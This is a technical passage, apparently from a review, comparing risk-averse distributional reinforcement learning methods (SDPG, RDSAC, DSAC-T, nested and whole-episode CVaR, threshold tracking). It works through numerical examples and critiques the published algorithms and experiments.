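The printed penalty at level α equals the correct penalty at level Φ(α), which ranges only from 0.5 to 0.84 as α goes from 0 to 1. An agent trained with the printed formula would therefore be neither very cautious nor fully risk-neutral at any α.

The five-outcome example shows the second problem. The risky action has a mean of 6.4 and a standard deviation of 8.6, and the safe action has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.4. At α = 1, the agent should compare the means and choose the risky action. With the printed penalty, the risky action scores 3.9 and the safe action scores 4.6, so the agent chooses the safe one.

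The paper does not make clear which formula the experiments used. Its appendix repeats the printed form and calls the multiple a constant that depends on α, and the paper links to code for the methods it compares against but not for its own. Either formula could produce the reported shift from cautious to aggressive driving, because both penalties shrink as α grows. If the code used the printed formula, the policies labelled α = 0.02 or 0.1 in those driving tests optimised something close to the mean of the worse half of returns.

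### Returns as random samples

Singh and colleagues objected that assuming a Gaussian may lose the advantage of learning a distribution. Their method adds CVaR to sample-based distributional policy gradient (SDPG), which assumes no particular shape for the return distribution. The SDPG critic takes a state, an action and a random number drawn from a standard normal distribution, and outputs one possible return, so 51 random numbers give 51 sample returns.

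For each recorded step, the agent generates 51 return samples for the current state and action. To form the targets, it generates another 51 samples for the next state and the action the policy would take there, multiplies each by γ and adds the reward. It then sorts the current samples from lowest to highest and treats them as estimates of the quantiles at levels 0.5/51, 1.5/51, and so on. The quantile Huber loss compares each sorted sample with all 51 targets, which makes 2,601 pairs per step.

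An IQN critic takes the quantile level as an input, so it can output the quantile at level 0.05 directly. In SDPG, the random number used to generate a sample has no fixed relation to the quantile level, so the agent has to generate all the samples and sort them to find the ones in the tail.

The risk-averse actor averages only the lowest 51α of the 51 samples, rounded down. Once the random numbers are fixed, each sample is a differentiable function of the action, so the gradient is the average slope of these worst samples. At α = 0.5, 25 of the 51 samples influence the actor. At α = 1 all of them do, and the method is the original SDPG.

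During data collection, the agent adds Gaussian noise to the deterministic policy's actions so that the replay buffer contains some variety.

### RDSAC

Ma and colleagues published a preprint of their algorithm in 2020 and a journal version in 2025. They started from soft actor-critic (SAC), whose policy samples its actions at random and receives a bonus for doing so. The bonus at each step is −β log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability density of the chosen action and β is a constant called the temperature, set to 0.2 in most of their tasks. Less likely actions receive a larger bonus, so the policy keeps trying different actions. The average bonus is β times the policy's entropy, which measures how spread out its actions are.

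DSAC, the risk-neutral version, replaces SAC's mean-only critic with a quantile critic of the IQN type. It learns one distribution for the sum of rewards and bonuses. RDSAC, the risk-sensitive version, splits this into a distribution of discounted rewards, Z_R, and a distribution of discounted entropy terms, Z_H. The two share all the critic's layers except the last. The actor then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\rho(Z_R)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}[Z_H]-\beta\log\pi(a|s)\big]$$

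The distortion ρ applies only to the rewards. If it applied to the sum of the rewards and the bonus, a low bonus would count as a bad outcome, just as a fall does, and the agent would avoid variation in the bonus even when the robot was safe.

The random actions also change where the robot goes and the rewards it receives, and this variation stays in Z_R even after the split. A risk-averse RDSAC actor should therefore prefer states in which its own random actions do little damage.

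The equations for this split appear to contain a misprint. The definition of Z_H leaves out the temperature, but the recursion for Z_H includes it, and the actor's objective multiplies by it again. Taken literally, the equations would give future bonuses a weight of 0.04 instead of 0.2.

Ma and colleagues print a step-by-step algorithm only for risk-neutral DSAC. With the changes they describe for RDSAC, one update goes as follows:

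1. The agent draws 256 recorded steps from a replay buffer that holds up to a million.
2. It splits the interval from 0 to 1 at random into 64 bands and uses the midpoint of each band as a quantile level. It does this once for the targets and once for the predictions.
3. For each recorded step, it draws a next action from the target policy, a slowly changing copy of the actor.
4. It evaluates that action with two target critics, which are slowly changing copies of the two critics it is training. At each level it keeps the lower of the two values.
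5. It multiplies the reward quantiles by γ and adds the reward, which gives the targets for Z_R. For Z_H, it subtracts the log-probability of the next action from the entropy quantiles and multiplies the result by γ.
6. It computes the quantile Huber loss over all 64 × 64 pairs, with each target weighted by the width of its band, and adjusts both critics to reduce it.
7. It draws a new action for the current state, computes the distorted score of the reward quantiles, and adds the entropy terms. The action is a differentiable function of the actor's output and a random number, so the gradient can pass through it to the actor.
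8. It moves each target network 0.5% of the way towards its trained counterpart.

Step 2 uses random bands because random levels performed better than fixed ones and needed fewer parameters than a method that trains an extra network to propose levels.

Using the lower value in step 4 reduces overestimation. The actor is trained to choose actions with high value estimates, and some of those estimates are high only because of critic errors. Two separately trained critics rarely have the same errors, so the lower of their values is less likely to be inflated. TD3, an actor-critic method from 2018, introduced this technique for critics that output a single number. With distributional critics, the designer must also choose which quantity to take the minimum of.

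Suppose the first critic's five quantiles for an action are −10, 6, 10, 12 and 14, and the second's are −4, 4, 9, 13 and 16. Their means are 6.4 and 7.6. Taking the minimum at each level gives −10, 4, 9, 12 and 14, with a mean of 5.8. As Ma and colleagues point out, the mean of these minimums can never be higher than the lower of the two critics' means. Their printed algorithm uses the quantile-by-quantile minimum for both the critic and the actor, although the text at one point gives the actor the lower of the two means.

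They conclude that lower estimates make the critic more accurate. That doesn't follow, since an estimate can also be too low. Their evidence is that DSAC's two critics disagreed less than SAC's over the last million training steps on five MuJoCo tasks, but two critics can agree and both be wrong.

Taking the minimum also makes an RDSAC policy somewhat more pessimistic than its α suggests, especially where the two critics disagree about the tail. In the example, CVaR at 0.4 is −2 under the first critic and 0 under the second, but −3 after the quantile-by-quantile minimum. The same added pessimism applies to the trading agent in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker* (2026), which combines TD3 with two quantile critics and takes the minimum at each level.

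Learning the distribution helped even when the actor maximised only the mean, most clearly on the hardest tasks. On Humanoid, which has 17 joint torques, DSAC reached an average best return of 8,673 over six training runs, against 6,547 for SAC. On HalfCheetah, the gap between them (15,725 against 15,148) was well within the spread between runs.

### Two algorithms called DSAC

Another group uses the name "distributional soft actor-critic" (DSAC) for a separate algorithm, which also adds a distributional critic to SAC but has no risk-averse form. *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Three Refinements* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2023; published in a journal in 2025) describes the second version of that algorithm, called DSAC-T or DSACv2.

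| | DSAC and RDSAC (Ma and colleagues) | DSAC-T (Duan and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Return distribution | Quantiles, any shape | Gaussian |
| Critic's loss | Quantile Huber | Likelihood of a sampled return |
| Use of the two critics | Lower value at each quantile level | Whole distribution with the lower mean |
| Actor maximises | Mean (DSAC) or distorted score (RDSAC) of the rewards, plus entropy | Mean plus entropy |
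| Purpose | Better learning; control of risk | Less overestimation |

Duan and colleagues use the variance of the learned return distribution to improve the estimate of its mean. Their earlier analysis found that overestimation shrinks as this variance grows. The first version of their algorithm was unstable because its critic learned from one randomly sampled return at a time, and part of the critic's gradient contains the squared error divided by the cube of the standard deviation, which can become very large. That version also required rescaling the rewards by hand for each task.

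DSAC-T addresses these problems with three refinements. It uses the expected target instead of a random one when it updates the mean. It trains two critics and uses the distribution with the lower mean. It also sets the clipping range and the size of the updates from the learned variance, so both adapt to the scale of the rewards.

Members of the same group released a later version, DSAC-D, in *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Diffusion Policy* (2025). *FastDSAC* (2026), a method for humanoid robots, builds on DSAC-T and keeps the first two refinements. One could compute a Gaussian CVaR from DSAC-T's critic, as in worst-case policy gradients, but its actor does not use one, so DSAC-T's results are not evidence about risk-averse training.

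### Errors in the tail

A risk-averse actor depends on the part of the distribution that is hardest to learn. Of SDPG's 51 samples, only about five fall in the worst tenth. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026), which applies CVaR to costs, averages the worst αN of N predicted quantiles, rounded up, so a small α leaves only a few. The critic in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker* has 99 quantile levels, only one of which lies in the lowest 1%. CVaR at 0.01 therefore equals that single quantile, so the study trains no separate agent for CVaR at that level.

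A small sample also makes the score noisy. Suppose a walker earns 100 but falls and earns 0 with probability 0.02, and the critic has learned this distribution perfectly. The true CVaR at 0.1 is 80. A batch of 51 random samples contains no fall about 36% of the time, and the worst five samples then average 100. With one fall they average 80, and with two falls 60. Averaging over 256 recorded steps reduces this noise, but many of the individual gradients contain no information about falling.

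IQN and RDSAC can avoid this problem by moving all their levels into the worst tenth when they compute the score, but they still depend on how well the critic has learned that region. During training, only about six of RDSAC's 64 levels are in the worst tenth, and the replay buffer must contain enough falls for the estimate there to be accurate.

Estimates of very low quantiles also fall faster than they rise. At level 0.01, the loss weights a target below the prediction 99 times as heavily as one above it, so a single mistaken low target can lower the estimate quickly, and it takes many correct targets to raise it again. Taking the minimum of the twin critics makes low targets more common.

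A Gaussian critic needs no tail samples, but its tail depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. For the equally likely returns −10, 6, 10, 12 and 14, a Gaussian with the correct mean and standard deviation gives a CVaR of about −5.7 at α = 0.2, while the true value is −10. At α = 0.05, the Gaussian gives −11.4, which is lower than any possible return.

The Gaussian fails in this example because the distribution is lopsided, with one bad outcome and four good ones, and a rare collision produces the same pattern. Tang and colleagues defend the Gaussian partly because a collision has a fixed penalty in their driving simulator, so losses are bounded and a light-tailed distribution is not very restrictive. But the losses in this example are bounded too. They also argue that the Gaussian describes only one action in one state, so the returns from a state can still have several peaks when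 different actions lead to different results. That doesn't help if the same action only sometimes leads to a collision, which can easily happen in their simulator because other cars yield, ignore the agent or accelerate at random. *Every minute counts* chose quantiles over a Gaussian for its wind farm because returns may be skewed or heavy-tailed.

Reward clipping can also remove the tail of the return distribution before the critic learns it. Ma and colleagues report that they clipped rewards to between −10 and 10 in all their experiments. In one of their risk tasks, a four-legged robot that enters a danger zone may incur a penalty of 200. If they clipped rewards in that task too, the critic learned from penalties of at most 10, and the policy was trained on a much milder risk than the task description states.

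The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, also matters. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) trains its reward critics with an optimiser that deliberately adds noise. When the researchers also used it for the quantile critic of costs, training became unstable, the CVaR estimates were inaccurate and the agent broke its cost limits, so they returned to a standard optimiser for that critic.

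## Per-state, nested and whole-episode risk

The risk-averse actors described so far adjust each action to raise the CVaR, or another distorted score, of the return from the current state onward. A designer who sets α = 0.1 may instead care about the worst tenth of whole episodes. This distinction doesn't matter for the mean, because a policy that maximises the mean return from every state also maximises it over whole episodes. CVaR lacks this property, so the designer must choose which quantity the agent should maximise.

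### Three definitions

Whole-episode CVaR, which many papers call static CVaR, is the CVaR of the return as seen from the initial state s₀:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(Z^\pi(s_0)\big)$$

The policy π may use everything that has happened so far in the episode.

Nested CVaR, or dynamic CVaR, applies the measure again at every step. Its value D satisfies

$$D^\pi(s,a)=\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[\,r+\gamma D^\pi(s',\pi(s'))\,\big]$$

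Each CVaR in this recursion covers only one step's randomness. It treats the next state's value as a sure payoff, although that value is itself a CVaR of uncertain rewards.

The per-state tail rule chooses, in every state,

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\ \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(Z^\pi(s,a)\big)$$

Here Z^π is the critic's undistorted return distribution. Unlike nested CVaR, this rule uses CVaR only to choose actions, not to compute the critic's targets. Lim and Malik, in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (2022), call it Markov action selection, and Moghimi and Ku call it an iterative risk measure.

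Worst-case policy gradients, risk-averse SDPG and RDSAC all follow the per-state rule, but use a gradient instead of searching over actions. The per-state, nested and whole-episode objectives can differ only if randomness occurs at more than one step.

### Why earlier rewards can matter

CVaR can also be written as a maximum over a threshold b:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\max_b\Big\{b-\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(b-Z)_+\big]\Big\}$$

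The term (b − Z)₊ is the shortfall, the amount by which the return Z falls below b, or zero if it doesn't. The best b is the α-quantile of the return. Once b is fixed, the agent should minimise its expected shortfall, which depends on how much reward it has already collected.

In an invented episode with α = 0.5 and no discounting, the first reward is 0, 8 or 12, each with probability one third. The agent then chooses between a sure 4 and a gamble that pays 0 or 10 with equal probability. The best threshold is 12.

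| First reward | Still needed | Expected shortfall, sure 4 | Expected shortfall, gamble | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12 | 8 | 7 | Gamble |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Sure 4 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Either |

This policy has a whole-episode CVaR of 7.33. A policy that ignores the first reward can reach at most 6.67, by always taking the guaranteed reward of 4.

Lim and Malik write that an agent can take more risk once it has collected a lot of reward, while Moghimi and Ku write that it becomes more cautious after good luck. The table shows both effects. When the agent has collected 0, every outcome falls short of the threshold, so only the mean matters and the gamble is better. At 8, the threshold is within reach and the cautious choice is better. At 12, the agent has already met the threshold, so what follows doesn't affect CVaR.

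The plan is also time-inconsistent. An agent that recomputed CVaR after a first reward of 0 would score the gamble at 0 and the sure reward at 4, so it would abandon the gamble that its original objective called for. Luo and Delage (2026) note in *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* that most whole-episode measures have optimal policies that depend on history. The exceptions they list are the mean and the lowest and highest possible returns.

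### Caution that comes from the rule

The per-state rule can go wrong even if the best policy doesn't depend on history. In the third counterexample of Lim and Malik, the agent has no choice in the first state. With probability p it earns 0 and moves to a second state, and otherwise it earns 1 and the episode ends. In the second state it can take a small certain reward ε or gamble, earning 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. Let p = 0.5, α = 0.4 and ε = 0.01, again without discounting.

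1. In the second state, the gamble pays 0 half the time. Its worst 40% of outcomes are all 0, so its CVaR is 0.
2. The sure reward has a CVaR of 0.01, so the per-state rule selects it.
3. Seen from the first state, the return is now 0.01 or 1 with equal probability. The worst 40% of episodes all return 0.01, and the whole-episode CVaR is 0.01.
4. If the agent always gambles instead, it ends with 0 only when it loses twice, which has probability 0.25. The worst 40% of episodes then consist of 25% that return 0 and 15% that return 1, so the CVaR is 0.15 / 0.4 = 0.375.

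The per-state policy also has the lower mean, 0.505 against 0.75, so its caution improves neither measure. Because the agent reaches the second state in only half of all episodes, the worst 40% of outcomes there are the worst 20% of episodes, a much smaller tail than the designer specified. At level 0.8, which would match the whole-episode aim in this state, the gamble scores 0.375 and beats the sure reward.

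Zhou and colleagues give an example with a larger loss. The agent makes two decisions in a row, each between a sure −5 and a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. At α = 0.1, a single gamble has a CVaR of −10, so under the per-state rule the agent takes the sure −5 in the second state. Given that choice, gambling in the first state has a CVaR of −15 and the sure option has a CVaR of −10, so the agent takes the sure −5 both times, for a total of −10. Gambling both times would give a whole-episode CVaR of 79 (the paper prints 7.9, apparently an error in dividing by α) and a mean of 178.

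Over an episode, gains on some independent gambles partly offset losses on others, but a rule that evaluates only the last gamble doesn't account for this. Lim and Malik tested this effect on a task with three successive decisions, each between a reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and a reward with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. The best stationary policy for the whole episode takes the riskier reward every time once α exceeds about 0.63, but the per-state rule takes the safer reward in the last state until α reaches about 0.83.

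Some of the caution of a policy trained this way therefore comes from restarting the CVaR calculation in every state rather than from the chosen level α. The size of this effect depends on the task, so α alone does not determine it.

### Nested CVaR errs in both directions

Under nested CVaR, the value of a state doesn't depend on earlier rewards. The recursion is a contraction, meaning that each application shrinks the difference between any two estimates to at most γ times its previous size. Repeated updates therefore converge, and some stationary, deterministic policy is optimal. However, the resulting value is hard to interpret.

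In the first counterexample of Lim and Malik, the agent chooses at the start between a sure ε, here 0.01, and a two-stage gamble. With p = 0.5, the gamble leads with equal probability to a state that pays 1 for certain or to a state that pays 0 or 1 with equal probability. At α = 0.4, nested CVaR values the uncertain state at 0. This makes the first stage an even chance of 0 or 1, whose worst 40% is also 0, so the agent takes the sure 0.01. Yet only a quarter of episodes with the gamble return 0, and its whole-episode CVaR is 0.375. Nested CVaR is lower because it averages over the worst 40% at each stage rather than once over the whole episode. The per-state rule correctly chooses the gamble, because it evaluates the gamble's true return distribution from the start state.

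Their second counterexample produces the opposite error but requires different numbers, such as p = 0.7 and α = 0.5. The gamble reaches a promising state with probability 0.7, and that state returns 1 with probability 0.7. Every other outcome returns 0. The promising state's CVaR is (0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1) / 0.5 = 0.4. One step earlier, the nested CVaR is (0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.4) / 0.5 = 0.16, so the agent prefers the gamble to a sure 0.01. But the gamble returns 0 in 51% of episodes, including all of the worst half, so its whole-episode CVaR is 0.

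A nested CVaR of 0.16 is therefore not the average over the worst half of episodes, or over any other fixed share. Nested CVaR and the per-state rule both fail on the third counterexample because they choose the guaranteed 0.01.

### Tracking a running threshold

Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 how to optimise whole-episode CVaR by adding one number to the state. This number is a threshold b, which the agent updates after each reward r to (b − r)/γ, the amount still needed from the next step on. For a given starting threshold, the current state and the running threshold are enough for the agent to minimise expected shortfall. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) explains that such a record keeps later decisions consistent with the original aim because it connects each action to the return distribution as seen from the start.

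The agent must also find the right starting threshold. In the version that Lim and Malik describe, it alternates between optimising the policy for the current threshold and resetting the threshold to the α-quantile of that policy's return. This process can get stuck on a suboptimal policy. If the agent starts with the cautious policy in their third example, whose 0.4-quantile is 0.01, the threshold is set to 0.01. In the second state, the sure reward then leaves no shortfall and the gamble leaves 0.005 on average, so neither the policy nor the threshold changes. With a threshold of 1, the expected shortfall is 0.99 for the sure reward and 0.5 for the gamble, so the agent correctly gambles. Searching over all starting thresholds avoids this problem but takes more computation.

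Learning also takes a lot of experience, because the agent may need to encounter the same step under many thresholds. Lim and Malik therefore keep a single return distribution for each state and action, as in ordinary distributional reinforcement learning, and use the threshold only to select actions. During both training and deployment, their agent picks the action with the smallest expected shortfall below the threshold. The training rule, or operator, is otherwise the usual quantile update.

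Their theoretical result requires the whole-episode problem to have a unique optimal policy that depends only on the current state, and training to use only thresholds that can occur under that policy. The operator then leaves the return distributions of the optimal actions unchanged. For the distributions of all actions to stay unchanged, the same policy must also remain optimal at every threshold that a single step with any action can produce. Even then, the result only shows that a correct solution stays correct. Whether training reaches that solution from an arbitrary start is an open question, although it did so on simple tasks with known solutions.

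In option trading with ten stocks, the threshold-tracking agent had a higher CVaR than the per-state agent, and the gap was largest at low α. On the Atari game Asterix, with α = 0.25 and three training runs, the threshold-tracking agent generally did best, while the per-state agent had a lower mean and CVaR than a risk-neutral one. These tasks all have a handful of discrete actions, so they provide little direct evidence about continuous control, such as choosing a walker's torques.

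Zhou and colleagues argue instead that the critic should estimate the return of the whole trajectory, including past rewards, and that the policy should see the history. In their two-gamble example, the first reward is still uncertain when the agent evaluates the second choice. The CVaR of the total return is 79 if the agent gambles again and −15 if it takes the sure −5, so it gambles.

This works because their history lists states and actions but not the rewards received, and because their analysis mostly assumes deterministic transitions. If the history included past rewards, they would add the same constant to every action's score, and CVaR would rank the actions exactly as the per-state rule does. With rewards left out of the history, however, the method could not distinguish the first rewards of 0, 8 and 12 in the earlier example, and would reach 6.67 instead of 7.33. The critique of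 the per-state rule is sound, but the proposed remedy falls short of the claim that it finds the optimal policy for every distortion measure.

The paper proves that improving a fully evaluated policy never lowers its score, but that the faster method of updating values directly may not converge. Its continuous test adds random penalties to Mountain-Car, in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. The history-based and per-state agents both combined TD3 with an IQN critic. The history-based agent clearly beat the per-state agent when the penalty scale was 0.5 or more, but the gap was small at 0.25 and below.

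### Rewards at every step

Bäuerle and Ott's formulation rewards the agent only at the end of the episode, when the shortfall is known. According to *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026), this delays feedback and, in tasks without a final step, allows a value of zero everywhere to satisfy the recursion, which contains no intermediate rewards. The recursion reaches the correct values only if the initial estimates belong to a restricted class of unbounded functions, which is hard to enforce with a neural network.

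Their solution is to pay the agent at each step for reducing the amount it still needs. In terms of the running threshold b, the new reward is

$$\tilde r=(b)_+-(b-r)_+$$

If the agent needs 12 and earns 8, it receives 8. If it needs 4 and earns 10, it receives only 4, because the surplus doesn't reduce the shortfall. If it is 3 above its target and loses 5, it receives −2. The discounted sum of these amounts over the episode equals the total reduction in shortfall, so the optimal policy doesn't change.

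The new recursion is a contraction on all bounded functions, so it converges to the correct values from any bounded initial guess. Because the reward alone determines how b changes, the agent can use one recorded step to update the estimates for every threshold on a grid. A single training run then covers all levels of α, and a final search over starting thresholds finds the best one for each α, which avoids the stalling problem.

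Rounding thresholds to a grid with spacing Δ lowers CVaR by at most γΔ / ((1 − γ)α). This worst-case bound can be loose. With rewards between −1 and 0, γ = 0.99, α = 0.1 and 5,000 grid points from −100 to 100, the bound is about 40, although returns only range from −100 to 0.

Muni and colleagues tested the method on a small grid where a robot is penalized 1 per move and 10 for entering a crater. Across ten runs, lower α led to fewer crater entries, and at low α the policies had a better CVaR than a risk-neutral policy. The experiments include no per-state agent and no continuous control task, so any advantage for a walker is still hypothetical.

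### A whole-episode actor-critic

Moghimi and Ku extend the threshold idea to spectral risk measures and continuous actions. They rewrite a spectral measure as the largest value, over concave functions h, of the expected h(Z) plus a term that doesn't depend on the policy. For CVaR, and for a mixture of CVaR and the mean, h has a single bend at the threshold. For measures whose weights fall gradually across all levels, such as dual power, h needs a bend at each of the critic's quantiles.

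Training alternates between two stages. The algorithm first takes the critic's estimate of the whole-episode return distribution at the initial state and uses a formula to compute the best h for it. It then trains the actor and critic with h fixed. Both networks receive S_t, the discounted reward collected so far, and γ^t, the current discount, as extra inputs.

The difference from the per-state rule is easiest to see in the weights that the actor puts on the slopes of the critic's quantiles. For a distortion function g with slope g′, the per-state and whole-episode weights are

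$$w_i^{\text{state}}=g'(\tau_i)\qquad\text{and}\qquad w_i^{\text{episode}}=g'\big(F_0(S_t+\gamma^t Z_{\tau_i}(s,a))\big)$$

F₀ is the cumulative distribution function of the whole-episode return. The per-state actor weights an outcome by its rank among the outcomes from the current state, and the whole-episode actor weights it by the rank of the resulting total among all episodes. Under CVaR, if every outcome from a state would leave the episode in the worst α share, the whole-episode actor weights them equally and maximises the mean. If no outcome would, all the weights are zero and the actor learns nothing from that state. Mixing the mean into the objective restores a learning signal, and Moghimi and Ku used this mean-CVaR objective in most of their tests.

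They prove that no round of the alternation lowers the objective and that the scores converge. The proof that the actor stage finds its optimum covers only finite sets of states and actions. The alternation is not guaranteed to find the best policy overall, and even an exact version would stall at 0.01 in Lim and Malik's third example if it started from the cautious policy.

For continuous control, they added random penalties to three MuJoCo tasks. HalfCheetah, for example, loses 70 points with probability 0.1 at each step on which it runs faster than a set speed. The agents maximised 0.2 times the mean plus 0.8 times CVaR at α = 0.2. Scores are averages over five runs, scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert 100:

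| Task and measure | TD3, risk-neutral | TD3, whole-episode | DSAC, risk-neutral | DSAC, per-state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah, mean | 82.2 | 97.7 | 80.9 | 78.6 |
| HalfCheetah, CVaR | 76.4 | 93.3 | 67.6 | 69.9 |
| Hopper, mean | 100.1 | 101.2 | 62.2 | 54.4 |
| Hopper, CVaR | 95.3 | 99.1 | 52.9 | 46.6 |
| Walker2D, mean | 82.3 | 97.2 | 75.6 | 80.2 |
| Walker2D, CVaR | 67.0 | 93.6 | 31.0 | 27.3 |

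The whole-episode agent beat the per-state agent in every row, but it is built on TD3 and the per-state agent on DSAC. On Hopper, risk-neutral TD3 led risk-neutral DSAC by 38 points in the mean, so most of the gap there comes from the base algorithm. Comparing each agent with its own risk-neutral version is fairer. The whole-episode objective raised CVaR by 17 points on HalfCheetah and 27 on Walker2D, while the changes from the per-state objective were all smaller than the spread between runs.

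Even in this comparison, part of TD3's improvement may come from the switch to a distributional critic, since TD3's critics ordinarily estimate only the mean. The large gains in mean return also suggest that the risk-neutral version had not trained well, because a policy trained on a tail objective cannot have a higher mean return than one that fully optimises the mean. Moghimi and Ku's discussion suggests that their DSAC baseline applied the risk measure to rewards and entropy bonuses together. RDSAC separates them, so the baseline's results are probably not results for RDSAC.

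The pattern was similar in a simulated HIV treatment task with α = 0.1, where the per-state objective raised DSAC's CVaR from 27.7 to 30.8 and the whole-episode TD3 agent scored 53.8. When the agents learned from fixed datasets, the whole-episode objective sometimes made results worse. On Hopper, it lowered the CVaR of TD3+BC, the version of TD3 for such data, from 56.6 to 43.4.

Only one of their experiments changes the rule while keeping the base algorithm the same. They trained TD3 with both forms of an exponentially weighted spectral risk measure, on a task where the agent trades an asset whose price drifts back to an average. The per-state version was more conservative and had lower mean returns at stronger risk aversion. This is the cleanest evidence that the per-state rule adds caution with continuous actions, although the task has only three state variables.

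### An actor-critic for nested risk

Luo and Delage optimise the nested objective directly, for CVaR and for another coherent measure, the expectile. The expectile at level α is the number y that minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Z-y)_-^2\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Z-y)_+^2\big]$$

Here (x)₋ is min(x, 0). Level 0.5 gives the mean, and lower levels penalise overestimates of the return more than underestimates. The expectile at level 0.1 is −3.7 for the risky action used earlier, with returns of −10, 6, 10, 12 and 14, and 3.8 for the safe action.

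Because the expectile minimises an average loss, a critic can learn it from one recorded step at a time, with r + γV(s′) as the target. V is the nested value of the next state. No such loss exists for CVaR alone, so they train two critics. One learns the α-quantile q of the target, and the other moves more slowly towards

$$q-\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\big(q-r-\gamma V(s')\big)_+$$

The exact policy gradient for nested risk would require episodes in which bad transitions occur more often than they really do. Luo and Delage replace it with a simpler update that raises the nested value of the policy's actions in whatever states the replay buffer contains. They prove that this update converges to the optimal policy for finite sets of states and actions, given exact values and a small enough step size. The risk measure averages over the policy's random actions instead of counting them as risk, so it doesn't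 penalize exploration.

The study's continuous-control test is an inverted pendulum that earns 1 per step for staying upright, with large random noise added to the reward whenever the cart moves to the right of a line. Over ten runs, both nested agents stayed out of the noisy region more than a risk-neutral agent did. In a lunar-landing task with discrete actions, the expectile agent had a higher whole-episode CVaR at 0.2 than the risk-neutral agent, but the CVaR agent had a slightly lower one. The study compares its nested agents with other nested methods and risk-neutral ones, but not with a per-state distributional critic.

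The CVaR agents in these two tasks used α = 0.9, the mildest of the three levels tried, and performance fell when α was too small. Luo and Delage suggest that strong risk aversion hinders exploration. Another reason may be that nested CVaR compounds the penalty for risk at each step. The pendulum's noise has a standard deviation of about 10 per step, so CVaR at 0.9 subtracts about 1.9 from a reward of 1. Over 300 undiscounted steps in the noisy region, the nested score is about −260. The whole-episode CVaR at the same level is about 270, because independent noise mostly cancels across steps.

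### The case for the per-state rule

The per-state rule has flaws, but it requires only a change to the actor's score, with no extra inputs, outer loop or search for a starting threshold. The resulting policy depends only on the current state, so it also suits a robot that runs continuously, with no natural episode start from which to count rewards.

The per-state approach also often gives reasonable results. In Moghimi and Ku's trading task, a per-state DSAC agent and their whole-episode TD3 agent reached similar CVaR at 0.2, the measure both were trained on. The main difference was that the per-state agent had a lower mean. In the Mountain-Car tests, the per-state agent lost little when the random penalties were small.

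For some robots, the per-state rule may be closer to what the designer wants. An agent that maximises whole-episode CVaR can become risk-neutral after a bad start, like the one that gambles after a first reward of 0. A walker that has already lost most of its reward would then accept a high risk of another fall for a slightly higher mean return. If every fall can damage the machine, a policy that is equally careful whatever it has earned is easier to justify, even though its whole-episode CVaR may be lower.

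## CVaR as a limited adversary, and how a learned adversary differs

CVaR is the average of the worst returns, but it also equals the mean return after an imaginary opponent has interfered with the outcomes. This equivalence is the main theoretical reason to expect a risk-averse policy to be robust as well as cautious. How robust the policy is depends on what the opponent is allowed to do, and this opponent can do far less than the adversary that Pinto and colleagues train alongside a walker.

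### Making bad outcomes more likely

Suppose an opponent can change the probability of every outcome before the agent's mean return is calculated. It may multiply each probability by any factor between 0 and 1/α, provided the probabilities still add up to 1. The lowest mean it can cause is the CVaR at level α:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min_{\xi}\Big\{\mathbb{E}[\xi Z]\;:\;0\le\xi\le\tfrac{1}{\alpha},\ \ \mathbb{E}[\xi]=1\Big\}$$

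The factor ξ multiplies each outcome's probability and can differ between outcomes. This formula is the dual form of CVaR. The opponent does best by multiplying the probabilities of the worst outcomes by 1/α until they add up to 1, and setting the rest to zero. For the risky action with five equally likely returns (−10, 6, 10, 12 and 14) and α = 0.4, the opponent raises the probabilities of the two worst returns from 0.2 to 0.5 each. The mean is then −2, the same CVaR as before.

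Suppose a walker earns 0 if it slips, which happens with probability 0.02, and 100 otherwise. At α = 0.1 the opponent can multiply the probability of a slip by up to 10, raising it to 0.2 and lowering the mean from 98 to 80. If the probability were 0.1 or more, the opponent could make a slip certain. But it can't introduce a slip that the simulator never produces, because multiplying a probability of 0 leaves it at 0. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, call 1/α a perturbation budget and note that multiplication affects only events that already have some probability.

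A different limit on the opponent gives a different risk measure. Entropic value at risk limits how far the opponent can move the whole distribution, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) studies it alongside CVaR. At α = 0.1, this opponent can raise the probability of a slip from 0.02 to about 0.735, so the walker scores only 26.5. It is much harsher than CVaR's opponent at the same α, but it also cannot assign any probability to impossible events.

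### One budget for the whole episode

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, extended the dual form to episodes with many steps. At each step t, the opponent multiplies the probabilities of the possible next states by factors δₜ. Along every possible path, the product of the factors must stay within one budget:

$$\delta_1\,\delta_2\cdots\delta_T\;\le\;\tfrac{1}{\alpha}$$

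They showed that the lowest mean return under this constraint is the whole-episode CVaR at level α. They work with costs, so their opponent raises the mean cost as far as the same budget allows. As printed, each factor depends only on the current state and the next one, but the opponent's best choice can also depend on how much of the budget earlier steps have used.

Lim and Malik's third example shows how the budget works. An agent that always gambles ends with 0 if it loses two fair gambles in a row, and with 1 otherwise. At α = 0.4 the budget is 2.5. The adversary uses a factor of 2 to make the first loss certain, which leaves 1.25 for the second gamble. That raises the probability of losing the second gamble from 0.5 to 0.625. The mean return is then 0.375, which is the whole-episode CVaR found earlier.

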